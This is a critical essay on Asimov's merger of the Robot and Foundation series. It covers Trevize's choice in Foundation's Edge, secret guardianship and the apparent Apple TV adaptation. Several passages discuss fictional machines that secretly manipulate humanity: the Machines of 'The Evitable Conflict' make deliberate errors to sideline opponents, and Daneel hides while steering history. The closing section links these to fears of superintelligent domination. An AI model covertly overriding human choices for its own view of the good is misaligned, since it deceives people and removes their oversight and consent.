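Asimov's memoir indicates that he wanted the merger himself, although commercial pressure got him writing the novels. He wrote of overwhelming pressure from readers and publishers, but he was describing his return to the Foundation, not the addition of the robots. Wilkins believes that readers and publishers wanted Asimov's most popular creation in the Foundation universe, and that the intellectual challenge also fascinated him. According to the memoir, Lester del Rey, the friend who had nagged Asimov for a sequel, and his wife Judy-Lynn, both editors at Del Rey Books, advised him against merging the series because they thought his readers would prefer to keep them separate. His editors at Doubleday encouraged him to do what he really wanted, and he went ahead. Doubleday then used the merger to sell *Robots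 and Empire*, whose jacket promised a novel that "ingeniously interweaves all three of Asimov's classic series".

Asimov's reasons for joining the series are more open to argument. Reger attributes the decision to a lifelong taste for unity. Asimov's stories repeatedly move from quarrelling states towards a single government, and he defended this tendency against a patriotic reader in an August 1987 editorial, "Unification". He wrote that either a remote official or the local bully was going to govern him, and "I vote for the distant bureaucrat". On this view, he united his books as he hoped humanity would unite its nations. The parallel is attractive, but a political opinion from 1987 is weak evidence for why he made a literary decision several years earlier.

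Benford's explanation is closer to the books. He argued on the panel that both series are about control. The robot stories are about whether three laws are enough to control robots, and the Foundation stories are about whether anyone can control history. Handing history over to the robots joins the two questions. Benford also objected to the charge of self-indulgence, arguing that physicists look for unified theories and that a theory that covers more is better. Brin replied that in that case they should discuss the biology of quasars.

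Brin thought that Asimov was solving a problem he had created with the Second Foundation. A secret group of superior people, he argued, will sooner or later become a ruling class that looks after itself and its descendants. Robots have no children or personal ambitions, which makes them what Brin called "trustworthy eunuchs". In his account, Asimov then saw that robot rule left people with no control over their own future, and invented Gaia as the next remedy. The order of publication counts against that last point, since Gaia appeared in 1982, three years before the Zeroth Law and four before Daneel's confession. But the first half of his argument fits *Foundation's Edge* well, because the Speakers are petty and power-hungry, and the alternative to them is Gaia, which lives by a robot's rule.

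Wilkins offers the most detailed defence, though only of the 1982 novel. He noticed that Gendibal's old teacher calls him "Cub" and that Compor's rank in the Second Foundation is Observer. Both are ranks among the Eternals in *The End of Eternity*, whose secret, well-meaning management of history leads to a dead end. Wilkins concludes that the older book shows what the Second Foundation would do with an empire, and that *Pebble in the Sky* does the same for the First Foundation, whose empire would be "the first Empire reborn", rigid, bureaucratic and hated in the provinces. Gaia's counterpart is the robots, but Asimov names no particular story, so readers have to weigh the gentle robot of "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) against the pair in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), who decide that they deserve to be called human more than people do.

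The argument persuaded Wimmer, who withdrew his description of the cross-references as fan service. The shared vocabulary is evidence for it, and the pattern gives each of Trevize's three choices a history. But Wilkins had first read the novel as a boy, before most of Asimov's other books, and had taken the references for throwaway remarks. He saw the pattern only when he reread the novel knowing the other books. Whatever Asimov intended, few of the readers who made the book a bestseller can have noticed the pattern.

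### The case against the merger

Many long-standing readers disliked the merger. According to Wilkins, they had grown up with the robot and Foundation stories as separate works and saw joining them as a "pointless, self-indulgent exercise" that weakened both. Asimov Reviews is milder, finding the robots in *Foundation's Edge* unobtrusive, unnecessary and "virtually irrelevant to the plot". This underrates the robots, because Gaia cannot choose for itself while it follows a version of their First Law. Without them, Asimov would have needed another reason to bring in Trevize.

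The objection is much stronger against the later books. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* calls the robots one more group of superhuman controllers in a series that already had an embarrassing number. Each new layer makes the ones below it matter less. The Second Foundation had already reduced Seldon's mathematics to a plan that needed constant repair, Gaia reduced the Second Foundation to a tool, and Daneel did the same to Gaia. A reader who loved the trilogy for its idea that broad social forces shape history finds by 1986 that a single robot has been guiding it. The robot stories lose something too, because their pleasure lay in small, exact puzzles about how the Three Laws would make a robot behave, and the Zeroth Law is too vague to produce such puzzles.

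### The robots on television

Apple's television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, took up the merged history from the start. Its Demerzel is a female robot who serves a line of cloned emperors as majordomo and secretly rules through them. Britt recounts in *Apple's Most Epic Sci-Fi Show Just Teased The Spinoff We Really Want* that the producer David S. Goyer had to ask Fox, which holds the rights to the name Daneel, for permission to use it. The series did not confirm on screen that Demerzel and Daneel are the same robot until the eighth episode of its third season, in 2025. In that episode, a captive emperor meets a cult that worships a robot saviour called Daneel, and he recognises the name as one that Demerzel used when she "wore other faces".

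The writers also explained the missing robots in their own way. In the cult's re-enactment of ancient history, people outlawed robots after a great war and destroyed all but one. This is simpler and easier to believe than Asimov's version, but it loses his idea that the robots chose to leave.

The third season's finale departed from the novels, as Pak (2025) noted at the time in *Foundation Season 4*. Apple has confirmed a fourth season, which Hernández Luján (2026), in *Fundación temporada 4*, says will be released in 2027. Goyer has left, and according to Begeek's *Foundation saison 4* (2026), he said in August 2025 that he had written no scripts for the fourth season and that the new team was not following his overall plan. One critic, Prajapati (2026), speculates in *7 Storylines from the Books We Could See in Foundation Season 4* that the season could include Gaia and Golan Trevize.

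## Trevize's choice and the dispute over hidden guardians

Asimov's later novels changed the meaning of the choice at the end of *Foundation's Edge* by revealing that Daneel had arranged it. Trevize knows nothing about Daneel when he chooses among three offers in chapter 19, and he is choosing for everyone. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, puts the population of the old Galactic Empire at around a quadrillion. Only Gaia and the people in the nearby ships know that there is a choice to make.

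### The three offers

Branno wants a Second Empire at once, under Terminus, and she has the means to build it. According to Amazing Stories, she gloats that a squadron of her warships could beat the entire old Imperial Navy almost effortlessly. The same technology could bring the galaxy's worlds closer together and make them rich. She presents this to Trevize as freedom, although she had arrested him for speaking his mind.

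Gendibal would keep to Seldon's timetable and let the Second Foundation guide the resulting Empire. As Wilkins describes it, the First Speaker, Shandess, expects that future to be fairly benign, with people reasonably happy and the First Foundation keeping a good deal of power within limits. Wilkins doubts that the Second Foundation could deliver this, given its infighting.

Novi makes the grandest offer, a galaxy in which every inhabited planet would become as alive as Gaia and join the others in one larger life. Even the stars and the gas between them would take part. She says such a galaxy could favour life in ways nobody can yet foresee.

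Gaia objects that an empire founded on war would fall as the first one did, and that nothing new could happen in an empire run by calculation. Both criticisms are fair, and the preceding eighteen chapters support them. But neither shows that Galaxia would be better, and Trevize cannot test Novi's promise of benefits that nobody can foresee.

### Why Gaia asks Trevize

Gaia cannot choose for itself, so it relies on Trevize's gift for being right on little evidence. He cannot explain how he reaches his answers, and he dislikes being a "black box". Wimmer finds it strange that a series built on reducing history to mathematics should depend on a gut feeling, especially since Asimov was an atheist who served as president of the American Humanist Association. Wimmer thinks Asimov comes close to admitting that reason is not enough.

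Trevize's record of judgment in the novel is mixed. He is right that the Second Foundation survives, but he wrongly takes Branno for a fool and Compor for a friend. No one can check his most important judgment, the choice of Galaxia, because the only way to find out whether it is the right future is to build it.

### A decision that he could take back

In chapter 20, Trevize explains that he chose Galaxia because it will take a very long time to build, which leaves time to correct the choice if it is a mistake. Either Foundation would have acted immediately, and nobody could have undone the result. Choosing this way is sensible when you cannot tell which option is best, since it keeps the others open. It also lets Trevize act on his intuition without trusting it completely.

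The argument assumes that the other two choices are permanent. But by Gaia's own account, an empire run from Terminus would eventually destroy itself, though this might take a long time, since the first Empire lasted 12,000 years. Trevize is right that a victory for Branno would do permanent damage, beginning with the destruction of the Second Foundation, but he is wrong if he thinks that only Galaxia leaves humanity a way out.

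Trevize also sets no deadline for a change of mind. At the end of *Foundation and Earth*, in a passage quoted by Wimmer and Wilkins in *Home again, home again, in so many ways*, he says that humanity will be safe after "a few more centuries", which he calculates as little more than one ten-thousandth of the time that civilisation has existed. The calculation is wrong, since one ten-thousandth of 20,000 years is two years, but a few centuries is about how long Daneel needs to survive to see Galaxia finished.

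In practice, the chance to turn back would probably disappear much sooner. Suppose Gaia has joined ten worlds to itself and somebody then decides the project was a mistake. Separating those worlds would tear apart a living mind, and Gaia may not harm life or let others harm it. The rule that stopped Gaia from imposing Galaxia would then require it to defend what it had already built. One person can leave a shared mind, as the Mule did, but Gaia regards his departure as a terrible mistake and would be unlikely to let whole planets follow him.

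It is also unclear who would ask for a reversal. Trevize will be dead long before Galaxia is complete. Branno and Gendibal have forgotten that Gaia exists, and the rest of the galaxy never knew. People who have joined could still object, because Gaians can disagree with their planet, but they would have to persuade a mind they were already part of. In practice, only Trevize has the right to reverse the decision, and only while he is alive. He takes that right seriously enough to set off to find Earth, because he cannot be sure of his choice until he knows who removed the records of Earth and why.

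### The second reason

In *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize finds a reason for his choice that satisfies him better. Psychohistory rests on the unstated assumption that human beings are the only intelligent species. This may hold for one galaxy, but an intelligent species from another could invade. Reger quotes Trevize's conclusion that invaders who found humanity divided "will dominate us all, or destroy us all". Galaxia could meet them as one being, and Trevize believes nobody could turn it against itself.

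This second reason works against the first. In the 1982 novel, the great merit of Galaxia was that it would be slow to build. In the 1986 sequel, that slowness is a danger, because the invaders might arrive before Galaxia is ready, and reversing the choice would leave humanity defenceless. Trevize does not withdraw his earlier argument, but he can no longer rely on it.

Inaba finds the new reason unpersuasive. In the real universe, contact with another civilisation is very unlikely, and across such distances it would involve little more than exchanging information. Inaba concedes that the worry makes more sense in Asimov's universe, where ships travel faster than light. Even there, Trevize has no evidence of an invader and only thinks one is possible. His confidence in Galaxia's unity is also poorly founded, since the Mule came from Gaia and conquered much of the galaxy.

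Asimov himself undermines the argument in the book's last lines. Daneel's fifth brain is failing, and he plans to extend his life by merging with Fallom, a child the travellers rescued from Solaria. Over thousands of years, the Solarians have turned themselves into hermaphrodites who power their estates with their own brains, and they regard other people as half-human. Fallom is the nearest thing to an alien in the book, yet Daneel is one of the guardians of Galaxia, which is supposed to protect humanity from alien minds. Trevize feels a "twinge of trouble" as he remarks that the enemy is not already among them, and he does not look down at Fallom, who is watching him.

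### Who consented?

Gaia selects Trevize as the judge, brings him there, arranges the crisis and tells him his choices. He can pick any of the three, but he can hardly refuse to choose, because the rival forces stay locked together until he acts. He also has to decide before learning what he says he needs to know about Earth. *Review of Foundation's Edge*, at Kara.Reviews, is enthusiastic about the stand-off but calls the role that the Gaians force on him "ethically dubious at best".

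The list of choices is as suspect as the pressure. Nobody suggests leaving the galaxy's worlds independent, or telling people about Gaia and asking what they want. On the panel published by Bear and colleagues, Miller suggested that the robots somehow knew that humanity's future had to be one of the three. "That's what they tell Trevize," Brin answered. "They would put it that way, wouldn't they?" Inaba identifies Solaria as another missing choice. Its small population has withdrawn to one planet and lives as it pleases. Few readers would want to join it, but Inaba points out that Asimov rejects it without seriously examining whether a small, stable society could be good.

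Gaia then hides the result from everyone it affects. Seldon had a technical excuse for secrecy, because psychohistory fails once people know its predictions. Gaia has no such excuse, because Galaxia does not depend on a forecast. Gaia keeps quiet because the Foundations would resist if they knew, and their opposition is the best reason to think Gaia ought to ask them.

Miller thought it very important that a human has to make the final choice, however long Daneel has worked to prepare it. Brin thought the choice was a fraud. In his reading, the robots can justify almost anything under the Zeroth Law, but the older Laws still trouble them "like an itch to be scratched", so they would be more comfortable if a human ordered them to do what they had already decided to do. Brin argued that nobody could have a gift for always being right, so the robots must have raised Trevize to believe he had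 one. He thought they had moulded Seldon in the same way, giving him an obsession with predictability and then asking him to reduce society to equations.

Miller agreed this was plausible, but it goes well beyond what Asimov wrote. Trevize is a politician from Terminus, no scene shows robots bringing him up, and Gaia says it has left his mind alone. Brin also had a professional reason to doubt Gaia's word, because he was preparing his own Foundation novel. As he understood the terms, he had to respect the events in Asimov's books but could treat anything a character said as hearsay. Still, Brin's account explains something Miller's does not. If the Laws make Daneel want a human decision, they also give him a strong motive to make sure it is the right one. The reviewer at Amazing Stories, who ranks *Foundation's Edge* first in the series, similarly asks how free will can matter if robots have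 influenced every major figure in history.

### From the Machines to Daneel

Asimov had imagined benevolent control by machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. It takes place in the 2050s, when four regional governments have replaced the nations and vast computers called the Machines run the economy. The Machines should not make mistakes, but small errors have begun to appear. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, questions the heads of the regions and then consults Susan Calvin. She works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately to gently push their opponents out of positions of influence, because anyone who might destroy the Machines is a threat to humanity.

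Calvin explains the Machines' behaviour with a wider version of the First Law, which begins "No machine may harm humanity". This is so close to the Zeroth Law that *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious* dates the law to this story, 35 years before Daneel states it. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because only the Machines are now "inevitable" and wars and depressions can be avoided.

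Reger compares Daneel with the Machines as a paternal figure who moves humanity towards unity and saves it from its own irrationality. The comparison holds, but the Machines are much less well hidden. People built them, know where they are and bring them questions, and one clever woman can deduce what they are doing from a few production figures. Daneel has no known location where people can consult him. He is hidden even from the Gaians, whose planet he founded and who do not know who removed Earth's records.

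Scholars usually call this kind of control guardianship, a term from Käkelä's *Lectio praecursoria* (2017), a talk introducing a doctoral thesis on Asimov. Käkelä defines it as the constant management of humanity's course by enlightened heroes or other powers. People in Asimov's stories resent being managed because it limits their freedom, but the conclusion is usually that the guardians should stay secret and outside society, rather than that people should govern themselves. The guardians often have another hidden elite behind them.

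Käkelä connects the guardians with the cowboy hero, who ignores the usual procedures, saves the town and leaves. Asimov's heroes use their wits instead of a gun, and they stay to govern, which makes them start to look like tyrants. Daneel fits this description unusually well, because he has disappeared from view like the cowboy but has gone on governing for 20,000 years.

Käkelä argues in *Managing and Manipulating History* that Asimov and Robert Heinlein used a constant sense of crisis to justify manipulation, which solved each problem only temporarily and left everyone outside the elite with a predetermined future. *Foundation's Edge* supports this, though here the guardian, Gaia, has arranged the crisis.

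### Unity and what it would cost

Reger makes the best case for seeing Galaxia as Asimov's own ideal. In the essays Reger cites, Asimov thought that planetary problems needed planetary solutions, and by 1975 he was disgusted with the United Nations, which he called "a rather despicable forum" for national ambitions. The governments in his fiction keep growing, but even a galactic empire has rulers and subjects, a division that Galaxia removes. Reger compares Galaxia with Plato's *Republic*, in which a city resembles a soul and cannot be healthy while its parts are fighting. Before 1982 the series had something like Plato's ruling class in the Second Foundation, and Galaxia replaces it with a purpose that everyone shares.

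This explains why the idea attracted Asimov, but it does not show that he thought Trevize's choice was right. The political unions he admired were less intimate. He praised the thirteen American states for voluntarily giving up some of their powers, but the people of the galaxy get no vote on Galaxia. He also said that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to a local bully, but much of that bureaucrat's appeal is the distance, which a shared mind would remove.

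Brin objected most strongly to the loss of the individual. He called Gaia "a robot's idea of deification for humankind", a simple and predictable godhood that robots would still secretly guide. If he is right, humanity would still have rulers like Plato's, but hidden ones. He thought that Galaxia would permanently end "the adventure of human individuality", and he was sure that Asimov would have found a way past it if he had lived. In his own novel, Brin planned to represent the opposing view through robots loyal to Susan Calvin who reject the Zeroth Law and believe that people should know the truth about their past.

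Asimov had aired the objection at length in *Foundation and Earth*, where Trevize and Bliss argue about it from planet to planet. Much of what they see supports her view that isolated worlds go bad. On Solaria, the landowner Bander has everything it wants and chats pleasantly with the visitors while intending to kill them, and Bliss compares its society to a cancer. But the planetary mind is not always wiser than Trevize alone. Bliss mocks him for carrying weapons on Aurora, and his neuronic whip then saves them from a pack of dogs. On a later planet, though, she rightly distrusts the woman he has taken up with, who has infected him with a deadly virus. Wimmer suspects that Asimov made Bliss wrong as often as he did because he himself was uneasy about Galaxia.

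Wilkins shares that unease but still thinks Trevize chose correctly, given what Asimov's older books show about the other two futures. He also notes that the choice is unusual for Asimov, who nearly always sided with curiosity, because contentment comes first on Gaia.

Inaba begins with an ethical argument for Galaxia. A follower of Kant would say that each person is a separate whole and that nobody can add one person's happiness to another's. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that people were so indivisible. If a person is a collection of smaller pieces of consciousness, a group of people might form a larger person. Joining them need not kill anybody if nothing in their minds was lost, and the combined being might enjoy everything its members enjoyed. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could then welcome Galaxia.

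Inaba still rejects it on utilitarian grounds. Utilitarians count the happiness of every creature that can feel, so they cannot treat beings from other galaxies as enemies before meeting them. Inaba calls that chauvinism and compares it with the Spacers' contempt for other people, which Asimov condemned. Many different societies will also produce more art, science and invention than a single one, which makes everybody better off in the long run. Gaia could answer that its people keep their own personalities. But this diversity also needs places where people can try something everyone else thinks is wrong, and it is hard to see where in Galaxia they would go.

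The British critic David Langford complained in the games magazine *White Dwarf* in March 1983 that Asimov had rejected the trilogy's goal of a peaceful Galactic Empire, presumably because it sounded fascist. Langford thought this turned the first three books into "pointless chronicles of misguided effort". The dialogue also bored him, and he put the novel's length at 200,000 words, some 60,000 too many.

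His main point is hard to dismiss. A reader of the trilogy wants Terminus to survive because that will shorten the dark age and lead to the Second Empire, but in Foundation's Edge (1982) the Second Empire is a mistake that Trevize has to prevent. The Plan did still keep part of the galaxy in order for five centuries while Gaia waited for someone like Trevize to make the choice. That is much less than Seldon promised, though, and nobody on Terminus had agreed to work for it.

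### Readings that bring in artificial intelligence

Most of this argument is about politics and Asimov's books, but some scholars have also connected it with machines that people might build. Inaba points out that the young Asimov dismissed the fear of robots turning on their makers as a "Frankenstein complex", then returned to the problem in a subtler form in the 1980s. Daneel is loyal and kind, yet he controls humanity because he is more capable than people are and has concluded that they cannot safely manage alone. Inaba links this to current discussions of superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than humans, which include domination among the dangers. The comparison works if Daneel is not taken as a forecast. Inaba notes that Asimov probably did not foresee today's machines, which learn from statistics.

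*Judgement after Automation* (2024), an article from the University of Amsterdam, is more concerned with who can judge. It uses a distinction from Kant, later taken up by Hannah Arendt, between applying a known rule to a case and judging a case for which no rule is ready. Trevize judges in the second way in the two novels. He gives an answer where Gaia's rule provides none, then spends a whole book looking for the rule behind it. According to the article, Asimov's Laws rest on the assumption that only humans can judge in this way. *Judgement after Automation* argues that such judgement arises only in systems that include both humans and non-humans, and that the political question is who creates and maintains those systems. In Trevize's case, Daneel and Gaia created and maintained the system, and he learned about Daneel only after he had given his answer.
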